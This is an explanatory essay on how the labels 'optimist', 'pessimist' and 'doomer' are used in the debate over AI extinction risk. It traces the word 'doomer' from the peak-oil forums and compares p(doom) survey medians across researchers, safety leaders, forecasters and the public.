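# What "optimist", "pessimist" and "doomer" mean in the AI risk debate

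## The words and their several senses

People in the debate over advanced AI use "optimist", "pessimist" and "doomer" to label one another, and sometimes themselves. The debate is about whether AI could cause human extinction or a catastrophe of comparable size. Roughly, an optimist thinks this is unlikely, a pessimist thinks it is likely, and "doomer" is a disapproving word for a pessimist. But each word has several meanings in current use, and one person can be an optimist in one sense and a doomer in another.

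### Credence and p(doom)

A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim. P(doom) is the informal name for a person's credence that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The comparable catastrophe people usually have in mind is permanent disempowerment, in which humanity survives but loses control of its future.

P(doom) has no agreed definition of the event or the time span. Wikipedia's article on the term, in an August 2025 copy at Sizzltek, reports the criticism that people often quote a figure without saying whether it assumes that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work), what period it covers, or what "doom" means.

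The same beliefs can yield very different p(doom) figures, depending on what the question specifies. Suppose someone gives an 80 percent chance that developers will build AGI this century. If they do, she gives 10 percent to extinction and a further 15 percent to permanent disempowerment; if they don't, she sees no danger. Her p(doom) is 25 percent given AGI and 20 percent (0.8 × 25) without that condition. If the question covers only extinction, the unconditional figure is 8 percent (0.8 × 10). A question about the next ten years would presumably produce a lower figure.

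The same article lists published estimates, including 0 to 10 percent from Benjamin Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and more than 80 percent from Paul Crowley, a computer scientist at the same company. The two may well disagree that much, but they may also have been estimating different things, and readers can't tell from the figures alone how much of the gap comes from each.

### "Doomer" before AI

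*Doomer* is much older than the AI debate. Merriam-Webster gives two early senses: a person who pronounces a legal sentence, such as a judge ("doom" once meant a law or a judgment), and a person who foretells bad outcomes. The playwright Robert Greene used the word in the late sixteenth century. After that it seems to have been rare. Barry Popik, who collects the histories of American words, found very little use of it before 2005, when members of an internet forum about peak oil began using it. Peak oil is the point at which world oil production reaches its maximum and begins to fall, and many people on the forum expected industrial society to collapse as production fell.

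The earliest forum post that Popik found, from 23 February 2005, places "doomer" on a scale of outlooks. Its writer asked others to name the forum's best contributors and label each one an optimist, who expected no effects, a moderate, who expected serious effects that people would live through, or a doomer, who thought it was "all over for the human race". A month later another member refused to let a colleague call himself a doomer, arguing that nobody who thought all effort futile would have written a book and hundreds of posts, as he had. In August someone started a thread about being a happy doomer. Within half a year, one small forum had used the word for a forecast, for a belief that nothing can help and, jokingly, for a gloomy mood that people with that forecast need not share.

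Peak Oil Debunked's *Confessions of an Ex-Doomer* (2006) is the most detailed account from that period, though a hostile one. The writer, who used the name Doctor Doom, describes despairing after reading a website which argued that it was too late to switch to other energy sources and that billions would die. Doctor Doom found that some fellow doomers were fatalists, who saw no point in doing anything, and others were "powerdowners", who wanted to wind industrial society down to an agrarian one and seemed to look forward to it. After reading more about conservation and combining energy sources, Doctor Doom had a change of mind and became "what the doomers call an optimist", meaning anyone who did not think collapse and mass death inevitable.

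Doctor Doom did not accept that label either, preferring "realist" and keeping "real optimists" for people who placed the peak in oil production ten or twenty years off. The writer still thought that production was at or very near its peak and that society had to act at once. The writer was optimistic relative to the people who applied the label, but in absolute terms expected serious trouble soon. The AI debate has inherited this ambiguity largely unchanged.

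The word then spread to other subjects. By 2011 a Canadian blogger, Garth Turner, was applying it to people who expected house prices to fall by 80 percent. It later became the name of a stock internet character, a depressed 23-year-old man with a bleak view of the world. Know Your Meme's *Doomer* (2018) dates the drawing of him to 16 September 2018, when an anonymous user posted it to the message board 4chan. He represents a temperament rather than a particular prediction about oil or anything else.

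Most readers probably know "doomer" from the debate over climate change. Jonathan Franzen's 2019 essay in *The New Yorker*, "What If We Stopped Pretending?", argued that people could no longer avert climate catastrophe, and commentary on it brought the word to a general audience. The environmental news outlet Grist (2020) listed "doomer" among its climate words of the year, for people who are convinced that civilisation will soon collapse and so ask why anyone should bother to prevent it. The climate scientist Michael Mann argued against them that there was still time to act. This dispute is less about how bad warming will be than about whether it is worth trying to do anything about it.

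Merriam-Webster currently defines a doomer as an extreme pessimist, in general or about an issue "such as AI technology or the climate", often to the point of believing that nothing can be done. This definition fits the word's use in the climate debate well but is misleading for AI.

### Three views under one word

The word had reached the AI debate by March 2023 at the latest, when the blogger Scott Alexander called an essay "Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)". AISafety.info is a question-and-answer site from the AI safety community, that is, the researchers, organisations and forums that work on preventing catastrophe from advanced AI. Its entry *What is an "AI doomer"?* separates three views that can earn a person the name:

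- Extinction from AI is plausible enough to pay attention to, and to make sacrifices to prevent. Many AI researchers, policy analysts and heads of AI companies hold this view. A number of them signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published in 2023.
- Extinction from AI is highly probable. People who believe this generally think that humanity will probably fail to avoid it and should try anyway. The best-known examples are Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley.
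- Extinction from AI is inevitable, and resistance is not worth the effort. AISafety.info calls this sense common in other contexts, such as climate change, and uncommon among people who worry about AI.

These views differ widely. A company head who signed the statement may be building the technology at full speed, while Yudkowsky thinks the same work will probably kill everyone. A fatalist would have no reason to argue with either of them. Yet a newspaper can call all three doomers without misusing the word, and a reader who learned it from the climate debate will tend to take it to mean a fatalist.

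AISafety.info says that fatalism about AI is rare, but the site is part of the community it describes and offers no survey to support the claim. How people in that community act is some evidence for it. The argument from the peak oil forum applies here too, since people who write books, do research and press governments for action do not behave as if effort were pointless. The term "P(doom)" can add to the confusion because "doom" suggests a fate already settled. The number is meant as the probability that the catastrophe happens, not the probability that it is unavoidable.

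Some people in the field use "doomer" for a combination of beliefs. In a discussion on LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI safety debate takes place, one participant listed three: a high p(doom); a fast takeoff, in which AI changes the world little until it is already powerful enough to be very dangerous; and an expectation that such systems will behave as highly rational agents. Someone with a high p(doom) who expects disaster to happen in a different way is not a doomer in this sense. The participant objected to replacing the word with "AI pessimist" because that term described only the first belief.

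People also occasionally use "doomerism" for the claim that AI will put artists out of work, or for the claim that AI will always be weak, which is close to the opposite of what MIRI believes. Others use "doomer" for anyone gloomy about technology in general, which misdescribes many of the people called doomers. In the discussion beneath *An Explication of Alignment Optimism*, a forum essay, one commenter calls the MIRI researchers techno-optimists, since they expect humanity to settle other stars if it can avoid killing itself first. They are generally hopeful about technology other than AI, and they think extinction would be so bad partly because the future they hope for is so large.

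### "Optimist" and "pessimist"

As descriptions of a forecast, "optimist" means someone who thinks that catastrophe is unlikely and "pessimist" means someone who thinks that it is likely. But "optimist" is also the ordinary word for someone of hopeful temperament, and a person's temperament does not always match their forecast. A cheerful person can put the chance of disaster at 60 percent, and a despondent one can put it at 2 percent. Temperament and forecast probably correlate, since believing that everyone may die is bad for one's spirits, and low spirits may raise one's estimate of the risk. People admire a hopeful temperament and extend some of that admiration to low forecasts, as if believing that the risk is small were a virtue rather than a conclusion to be judged by evidence.

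"Optimist" can also describe someone who believes a particular effort will succeed. One forum commenter said he could count as an AI optimist because he thought a treaty to prevent superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) was quite achievable. Many people would call him a doomer for wanting the treaty. Similarly, a researcher may expect her own research to succeed but be pessimistic about whether companies will use the results.

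"Optimist" and "pessimist" can also describe expectations about how capable AI will become. Someone who predicts that AI will soon cure most diseases is an optimist about capability, and may take the danger seriously for that reason. A pessimist about capability thinks the technology will stall, and will usually have a very low p(doom) because a weak system can't take over. The linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru could naturally be called "AI pessimists" because they are severe critics of the AI industry, but they are just as critical of people who warn of extinction.

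*An Explication of Alignment Optimism* uses "optimism" to mean that a person's view has improved. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. The essay argues that the first AI systems to transform the economy may be rather stupid in many ways. MIRI's researchers had doubted that anyone could get such useful systems without dangerous abilities coming with them, but the essay takes today's language models as substantial evidence that it is possible. Such models might then help with alignment research before anything more dangerous arrives. Yet a reply beneath the essay, apparently by its author, calls a p(doom) of 50 percent "totally reasonable". Someone whose p(doom) falls from 80 percent to 50 has become more optimistic but still thinks disaster is as likely as not. Commenters objected that most of the risk may come from the far stronger systems that follow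 a few years later, and the author agreed that the good news does not mean alignment will solve itself.

A 2023 comment in another forum discussion argued that "optimism" and "pessimism" run together probability, utility and "steam". Probability is how likely an event is, and utility is how good or bad it would be. A plan has steam for a person when she predicts that she will carry it out and thinking about that prediction does not undermine it. If someone resolves to learn Greek but privately expects to give up in March, her plan has little steam, because the expectation saps her effort, which makes giving up more likely and so confirms the expectation. The plan has a lot of steam if she trusts herself to keep going and trusts that she will still trust herself next month. Steam therefore requires having something to do and believing that one will do it, but not believing that the plan will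 probably succeed.

The table applies these distinctions. The comment supplied the first three cases, and the last comes from a separate discussion.

| Person | How likely is extinction from AI? | How bad would it be? | Steam | Which label fits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone worried but at a loss | Below 1 percent | Extremely bad | None, for want of anything concrete to do | Optimist by forecast, pessimist by steam |
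| MIRI's researchers | Moderately to extremely likely | Extremely bad | High, for reducing the risk | Pessimist by forecast, optimist by steam |
| Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope | Unlikely | Extremely bad | High, for building AI and for aligning it | Optimist by both |
| Someone who would welcome AI in humanity's place | Likely | Good | Could be anything | Pessimist by forecast, optimist by utility |

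Few people hold the view in the last row, but it shows how broadly "optimist" can be used. Two people may both expect AI to end the human species, and one may count as an optimist because he is pleased about it.

### The "AI Optimists" dispute

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope are machine-learning researchers who argue that AI systems are easier to control than most of the safety community has assumed. In 2023 they and some allies took the name "AI Optimists", which is unusual in a debate where most labels come from opponents. People who fit the definitions of "doomer" seem to apply it to themselves mainly as shorthand or as a joke, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejects it. A name people choose for themselves is usually better evidence of what they believe than a label from someone else, which may reflect little more than the speaker's opinion of them.

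The name drew an objection from within the safety community. Belrose had written in a forum thread that an "Optimist community" was preparing critiques of the arguments for pessimism. A participant replied that no such division existed, and that most people who had thought hard about advanced AI did not see themselves as part of an optimist or a pessimist community. The participant's examples were Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, and Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician associated with MIRI. The participant also feared that naming two sides would help to create them. When a forecast marks people as members of a group, they let down their friends by changing it.

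Another participant thought this evasive. They said the effective altruism and rationalist communities, two overlapping movements from which much AI safety work grew, could accurately be described as pessimistic even if their members rejected the label, and that the Optimists had chosen their name in reaction to that pessimism. This participant also disliked the name, and had criticised it for encouraging tribal identities, but thought the Optimists were right that the communities were pessimistic.

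The objector then distinguished between identifying as a pessimist and having a pessimistic outlook, and denied that members of these communities do either, though with less confidence about the second. As evidence, the objector cited the views of a few individuals. Alignment researcher Rohin Shah had given a 90 percent chance in 2019 that AI would be safe without extra intervention. Paul Christiano, also an alignment researcher, had put the total risk at 10 to 20 percent in 2022. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, had given his own research plan better than even odds of working in time.

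The objector has the better case on identity, since nobody had founded a rival group called AI Pessimists. The evidence about outlook is weaker. A few hand-picked people are not a representative sample, and Wentworth's odds concern whether an effort will succeed, not how likely catastrophe is. The other figures don't settle the question either. The summary of Shah's interview called his 90 percent unusually high, which makes him an optimist among his colleagues, but it still leaves a one-in-ten chance that things go wrong. Christiano thought his own figure high enough to obsess over. Both sides could accept all these numbers and still disagree about whether the community is pessimistic, because neither had said whom they were comparing it with.

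### "Doomer" as an insult

Some people use "doomer" with no ill will. Staff at AI safety organisations in Berkeley have used it in conversation as a handy term for a cluster of views. One critic of the movement defended the word by saying that its members no longer had a name they endorsed. The critic wrote that they used to call themselves the "AI safety" or "AI alignment" community, but Yudkowsky had led a campaign to drop those terms and the replacement had not caught on. People now objected, the critic added, that "AI safety" meant a different group with different aims. The critic reasonably complained that this left only inaccurate or rude names, and chose "doomer" while accepting that it was rude.

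In politics, "doomer" is usually meant as an insult. In 2024 the California legislator Scott Wiener proposed a bill to regulate AI, and critics labelled its prominent backers "AI doomers" for supporting it, according to a January 2025 report in *Ars Technica* that Merriam-Webster quotes.

The largest outbreak of public alarm so far came in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, published a resignation post. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the online panic that followed as millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely put the odds of catastrophe at 10 or 20 percent, and sometimes far higher. Within days, President Donald Trump called the warnings a "hoax" and, on a call to a technology conference in Los Angeles, said that "the robots will not be taking over". *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) called this response Trump's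 "war on AI doomers". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, used the phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" for what he portrayed as a well-funded campaign that included former Biden administration officials. According to PJ Media's *Trump Goes After AI Doomers* (2026), Sacks and his podcast co-hosts also suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop", a psychological operation, tied to the election season and to the threat from open-source AI.

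"Doomer" here is an accusation about motive. Sacks's phrase does not depend on whether its targets put the risk at 5 percent or 95, or on whether they think anyone can reduce it. Some of the warnings that Trump dismissed came from leaders of the AI industry. The insult does not follow party lines exactly. The conservative outlet PJ Media used "doomers" in a headline, but the article's writer called talk of a manufactured hoax unhelpful and thought that people should listen to the warnings and act with caution.

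## Which group a label compares a person with

Jacob Coxon, whose resignation post set off the alarm of September 2026, had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him. Hubinger wrote that he put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at over 10 percent, and that Anthropic had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

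Many people outside the field took this as an admission of something intolerable. Axios asked its readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing did not know how to make it safe. Axios also reported that much of the commentary treated Hubinger's post as either a blunder or "fear marketing" by a company that was weeks away from a stock market listing and might be worth $2 trillion. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* reported a related theory that the biggest AI companies talk up the danger to attract regulation that would keep out new competitors. Coxon had denied in his post that the warning was a marketing stunt.

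People inside the field were much less surprised by the number. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10 percent within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Some gave far higher figures, and Hubinger's is moderate by comparison. A note in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) sets his estimate beside two of them. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 percent, without giving a time span. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years, assuming nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown.

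The message was hardly new. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Jan Leike's similar resignation post from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Coxon's passed 100 million within days. Lichtenberg notes that such a cascade of attention can amplify a true warning or a false one, so the number of views is not evidence for the claim. But a far larger audience was now judging the figure, and by different standards from those of people who had discussed such numbers for years.

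The Czech technology site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more and called that an absurdly high number. His figure is fairly low, though, among the twelve current and former employees of AI companies interviewed in a series by Palisade Research, a non-profit. Palisade says that it found them through its own contacts and that they are not a representative sample.

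### How "optimist" gets its cut-off

"Optimist" works like "tall". A man of 190 centimetres is tall among men in general but short among professional basketball players. Linguists call words like "tall" gradable adjectives. In his influential work on them, the linguist Christopher Kennedy argues that "tall" supplies a scale, height, but context sets the cut-off, often through a comparison class, which is the set of people or things the speaker has in mind. A speaker can name the class, as in "tall for a jockey", or leave the listener to work it out.

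"Optimist" and "pessimist" are nouns, but people use them in much the same way, to rank people by how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. A safety researcher who calls a colleague an optimist usually means that the colleague is optimistic for a safety researcher. A journalist who uses the same word is usually comparing the person with a different group, and neither says which group they mean.

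A person with credence p is a pessimist in comparison group C if p is greater than the group's cut-off, c(C), and an optimist if p is smaller. The same person can therefore be a pessimist in one group and an optimist in another without changing her credence.

The group's median is a natural choice for c(C), because half the group lies on each side of it and a few extreme answers do not pull it up or down the way they do the mean. In the latest large survey of AI researchers, the median was 10 percent and the mean about 18, so a researcher who says 15 is a pessimist compared with the median but an optimist compared with the mean.

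Kennedy's work also suggests a reason not to apply the median too strictly. A gymnast can be slightly taller than the average gymnast without being tall for a gymnast, because "tall" normally implies that someone stands out. A more demanding test would apply the labels only to the top and bottom quarters of the group. Among the leaders of AI safety organisations described below, people with estimates under 14 percent would be optimists and people with estimates over 50 percent would be pessimists. Someone with an estimate of 30 percent would be a pessimist by the median but neither by the more demanding test.

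Kennedy contrasts "tall" with words like "wet" and "dry", whose cut-offs lie at the end of a scale and don't depend on a comparison group. A towel with any water on it is wet, however soaked other towels are, and it is dry only when no water is left. "Doomer" works the same way when speakers use it for anyone who gives extinction more than a negligible chance, or only for fatalists. Readers who meet "doomer" therefore have to work out whether the speaker is comparing the person with anyone at all, which they don't have to do with "pessimist".

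### Where 10 percent falls in each group

Several groups have answered survey questions about this risk, and the results show how an answer of 10 percent would rank in each.

The highest figures from people who work on the problem come from the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields. In February 2026, before the meeting, its organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine agreed to have their answers published. The median was 25 percent and the mean 34 percent. The middle half of the answers ran from 14 to 50 percent, and the lowest was 5 percent. An answer of 10 percent falls in the lowest quarter, so a person who gives it is an optimist compared with this group.

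AI researchers give lower figures. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed them four times since 2016. It conducted its latest survey in December 2024, among people who had published at six leading machine-learning venues, and released the results in September 2026. On its general question, about future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, the median was 10 percent and the mean 18.3 percent, according to SMARTmania and the Hungarian business site Portfolio. Across all 1,489 answers to the three versions of the question, 51 percent of researchers gave 10 percent or more and 26 percent gave 25 percent or more. A researcher who says 10 percent is therefore almost exactly in the middle of this group, and neither "optimist" nor "pessimist" fits.

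Forecasters and the experts who work alongside them give even lower figures. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held a tournament in which superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, debated extinction risks with specialists. The median superforecaster put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. Someone who puts it at 10 percent is a pessimist compared with either group, and an extreme one compared with the superforecasters, because 10 percent is about 26 times their median.

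The Forecasting Research Institute's newest figures, from a standing panel it questioned in May and June 2026, concern a different event. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines it as an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The median expert gave this a 2 percent chance by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10 percent if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at intellectual and physical tasks. An extinction that took less than five years would count as such a catastrophe, so a consistent panellist can't give that kind of extinction a higher probability than the catastrophe. Someone who gives extinction a 10 percent chance is therefore at or above the median expert even in the rapid scenario, and well above it in the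 slow one.

An audience at Harvard is at the other end. In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a public talk there based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how 89 attendees answered AI Impacts' question by choosing one of seven ranges instead of giving their own number. Before the talk, their median answer was 40 to 60 percent, higher than the safety leaders' median. People who attend a talk on a book with that title are presumably not representative of Harvard or any wider population.

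The general public is the hardest group to compare a person with. Public First polled 2,100 American adults for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026, in the week after Coxon's post. The Express Tribune covered the poll in *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), and the Russian newspaper Kommersant gives the breakdown. Seventeen percent said that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent called it moderate, so 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk. These answers have no fixed numerical meaning, so the poll has no median to compare with 10 percent.

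| Group | What the question covered | Median | A person who answers 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard audience before the talk, March 2026 (89 people) | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI, no end date, companies largely unimpeded | 40–60% | Optimist |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 (59) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause, before 2100 | 25% | Optimist, in the lowest quarter |
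| AI researchers, December 2024 (1,489) | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI, no end date in the general version | 10% | Neither |
| FRI panel experts, May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid | Pessimist if slow, neither if rapid |
| AI experts in FRI's tournament, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% | Pessimist |
| Superforecasters in FRI's tournament, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | Pessimist, far above the median |
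| American adults, September 2026 (2,100) | Risk that AI destroys humanity, in words | None | Impossible to say |

### Why the rows do not line up exactly

The table shows where a person would rank in each group if they answered 10 percent to that group's own question. Hubinger answered none of these questions. His figure was for extinction alone over the next ten years, while the safety leaders' figure includes disempowerment and covers the rest of the century. So the table can't show that he is an optimist among them, and he may well not be.

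A person's estimate for AI takeover can be much higher than their estimate for extinction. In the discussion of the Summit results, one AI safety researcher put the chance of a takeover in the next ten years at 35 percent, well above the leaders' median. He mostly agreed with a colleague's estimate that a takeover would lead to literal extinction within the following three centuries about a quarter of the time, which implies about a 9 percent chance of extinction (0.35 × 0.25). If Hubinger sees the relation between takeover and extinction in the same way, his 10 percent for extinction would go with at least 40 percent for takeover, which would put him in the upper half of the leaders. He may see it quite differently. One of the Summit's own respondents put extinction below 10 percent but gave permanent disempowerment a significant chance, and remarked that disempowerment might not even be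 bad.

The leaders' question also covered every cause of extinction, not only AI. One respondent said most of their probability came from indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. The leaders' median for AI alone must therefore be at least a little lower than 25 percent, and the gap between them and AI researchers is a little narrower than it looks.

The size of the event can vary even more. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if business goes on as usual. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A million people is about one eight-thousandth of the world's population, and the financial threshold can be met without any deaths.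 NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* presented this result as a less alarming estimate than Hinton's 10 percent chance that everyone dies, and explained the difference. A reader who remembered only the two percentages would think that Hinton and the 272 experts agreed.

News reports often omit or change such conditions. Hubinger was talking about the next decade. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article attributes the same odds to researchers for "this decade", which will end in less than half that time, although the body of the article gets the period right. The headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* leaves out the period and adds the word "could". Read literally, it gives a more than 10 percent chance that AI will be able to kill everyone, which is a much weaker claim than the same chance that it will do so.

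Polls that use words instead of numbers are also hard to interpret, because several words can fit the same probability. The form at the Harvard event labelled the range from 5 to 20 percent "unlikely". A person at 10 percent would have ticked that box, but could also have truthfully told Politico's pollsters that the risk was moderate or even significant. So the 63 percent of Americans who see a real risk may include many whom safety leaders would call optimists, and the Politico poll doesn't show whether the public is more or less pessimistic than AI researchers. FRI did ask members of the public for numbers, though about a much smaller harm. They put the chance of an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 at 35 percent, compared with 62 percent for the median expert and 70 percent for the median superforecaster.

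The median also depends on who answers. The organisers of the Summit acknowledge that their sample leans towards people who have already decided that these risks deserve their attention. Critics in the same discussion thought that the invitations favoured one cluster of views within the safety community. One of them thought such a meeting might miss groups such as MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and academic machine-learning researchers. MIRI and the pause campaigners would probably have raised the median, and the academics would probably have lowered it, so it is hard to guess whether the reported figure is too high or too low.

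AI Impacts, by contrast, draws a large sample by a fixed rule, but it got replies from only about 10 percent of the 19,874 addresses it sent invitations to in the latest round, down from 15 percent in 2023. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a summary of the 2023 round, argued that researchers who don't worry about AI risk may not have opened the survey and would have answered differently. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected that the questions' framing promotes the idea of an AI apocalypse.

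AI Impacts has a good answer to the worry about who replied. Its *FAQ* explains that the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and that about 95 percent of those who answered any question in 2023 finished the survey. More importantly, respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had a median of 5 percent, the same as the whole sample. People with a special interest in the danger can't have produced that median. This does not rule out every bias, and Katja Grace, who wrote the FAQ, also runs the survey. AI Impacts found that women took part at about two-thirds of the overall rate and expected less extreme outcomes, but they were only about a tenth of the people it contacted, so the effect on the median is small.

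Smaller polls suggest how much the result depends on the sample. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers, and a little over four in ten gave an AI-caused catastrophe this century at least a 10 percent chance, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. That is somewhat below AI Impacts' 51 percent, even though Cybernews asked in the month after the September alarm. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put the chance at 60 to 80 percent, others thought it was low, and a third group said nobody knows enough to make an estimate, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. Medians leave out people who decline to estimate, so every figure in the table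 describes only those who were willing to give a number.

### The standard moves

A person's label can change even if their own estimate doesn't, because the comparison group's estimates can change. The median answer to AI Impacts' general question was 5 percent in October 2023 and 10 percent fourteen months later. A researcher who answered 7 percent both times would have been a pessimist among AI researchers in 2023 and an optimist at the end of 2024.

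The change in opinion was smaller than that doubling suggests. Many people answer such questions with round numbers such as 5 or 10, so the median can jump from one to the other when only a few answers change. In the latest round 51 percent answered 10 or more, so the median only just reached 10. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 38 to 51 percent of researchers had already given 10 percent or more in 2023, depending on the wording, and one of the three versions of the question had a median of 10 that year. The mean on the general question rose from 16.2 to 18.3. AI researchers seem to have become somewhat more worried, perhaps by a few percentage points, and a label that depends on the median will exaggerate the change.

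Safety specialists' estimates may have changed less. In an older survey of people doing long-term AI safety research, the median answers to two questions about AI greatly reducing the value of the future were 20 and 30 percent. The Summit's median was 25 percent. This is weak evidence because the questions and respondents were different, but it is consistent with AI researchers moving slowly towards a position that safety specialists held earlier.

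A group's estimates can also change within an hour. After Soares's talk, a moderated conversation and questions from the audience, the Harvard audience's median answer rose from the 40 to 60 percent range to the 60 to 80 percent range. Anyone who said 50 percent both before and after went from the middle of the room to its optimistic half. Most people kept the same answer, but 29 of the 35 who changed theirs raised it. People who had heard little about the subject moved most, with 60 percent raising their estimates and none lowering them. Of the ten people who called themselves experts, eight kept the same answer and two lowered it. Kestin and Soares point out that some attendees may have felt social pressure to report a higher figure after hearing the case for one.

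### Which group should be the default

Headlines about an "AI optimist" rarely have room to add "compared with other safety researchers". It would help if everyone used the same comparison group, and there are several to choose from.

Judged by knowledge, safety specialists are the best group to compare a person with, because they have spent years on this question, while most of the other groups answered it in a few minutes. But the people who study a danger are largely those who already believed in it. Someone who looks into AI risk, decides that it is tiny and goes back to other work will never attend a summit on it, so the median estimate among those who remain would be high whether or not the danger is real. If newspapers took the specialists as their standard, they would also have to use "optimist" for someone who puts the chance of human extinction at one in ten, and almost every reader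 would misunderstand them.

AI researchers know the technology, and most of them do not work on its dangers. AI Impacts chose its respondents by where they had published, not by what they believed, and has asked nearly the same questions for years, so their median can be tracked. But knowing how to build a system is different from knowing what a far more powerful one would do to the world. Kestin and Soares suggest that the researchers' choice of career could lead them to underestimate the danger, while their appreciation of the technical difficulties could raise their estimates. Respondents who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median as everyone else, which clears the survey of one kind of bias but also counts against treating its result as expertise. AI Impacts calls the answers rough estimates and thinks they are useful mainly because they refute the old claim that nobody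 who works in AI is worried.

By its own account, the survey also probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its names. A median of 10 percent doesn't show that researchers think about the subject much. Portfolio notes that when a different survey asked more than 4,000 of them an open question about their main concern, only 3 percent named existential risk.

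The case for comparing people with forecasters is that someone checks forecasters' accuracy. Bloomberg, in an article relayed by the Greek site Insider.gr, called FRI's surveys the best attempt it knew of, because FRI collects specific numerical forecasts and later measures how accurate they were. Bloomberg concluded from the surveys that AI will probably not kill everyone but that the odds are disturbingly high. But a good record on elections or oil prices may not carry over to an event that has never happened and that no one could score afterwards. Forecasters' record on AI itself is mixed. Kestin and Soares observe that AI systems reached the standard needed to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than ten years earlier than forecasters had predicted in 2021. The panel's figure also changes fivefold with the speed of AI progress, so anyone who uses it as a standard must first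 decide how fast that progress will be.

A chatbot does not provide a neutral standard either. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers AI Impacts' question, and the median answer was 10 percent. Kauk warns that these answers are not independent judgments and that the models are probably repeating their training data, including published polls of experts. A person who asks a chatbot whether 10 percent is a normal estimate may be getting the AI researchers' answer secondhand.

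The comparison with Boeing implies a different standard, the level of risk that society accepts from dangerous technologies. US aviation regulators want a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. US nuclear regulators use a benchmark of one accident that damages a reactor's core per 10,000 years of operation. A 10 percent risk spread over a decade is about 1 percent a year, roughly a hundred times the nuclear benchmark, and core damage doesn't necessarily kill anyone. Even the 3 percent risk that AI experts gave in FRI's tournament is about 0.04 percent a year up to 2100, or four times the nuclear benchmark.

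These limits are a good standard for deciding what risk to tolerate, but they don't show who is a pessimist. A person who puts the risk at 3 percent is well below the median of the safety leaders and of AI researchers. It would be odd to call her a pessimist because regulators would close a power station as dangerous as she thinks AI is. Her forecast is hopeful compared with theirs, even though almost nobody would accept a risk that high. Much of the confusion in September 2026 came from mixing up these two judgments. Insiders who said that 10 percent was an ordinary figure were comparing Hubinger with their colleagues, while outsiders who called it monstrous were comparing the risk with what they would accept from an aeroplane. Nanda made both comparisons, and they don't conflict.

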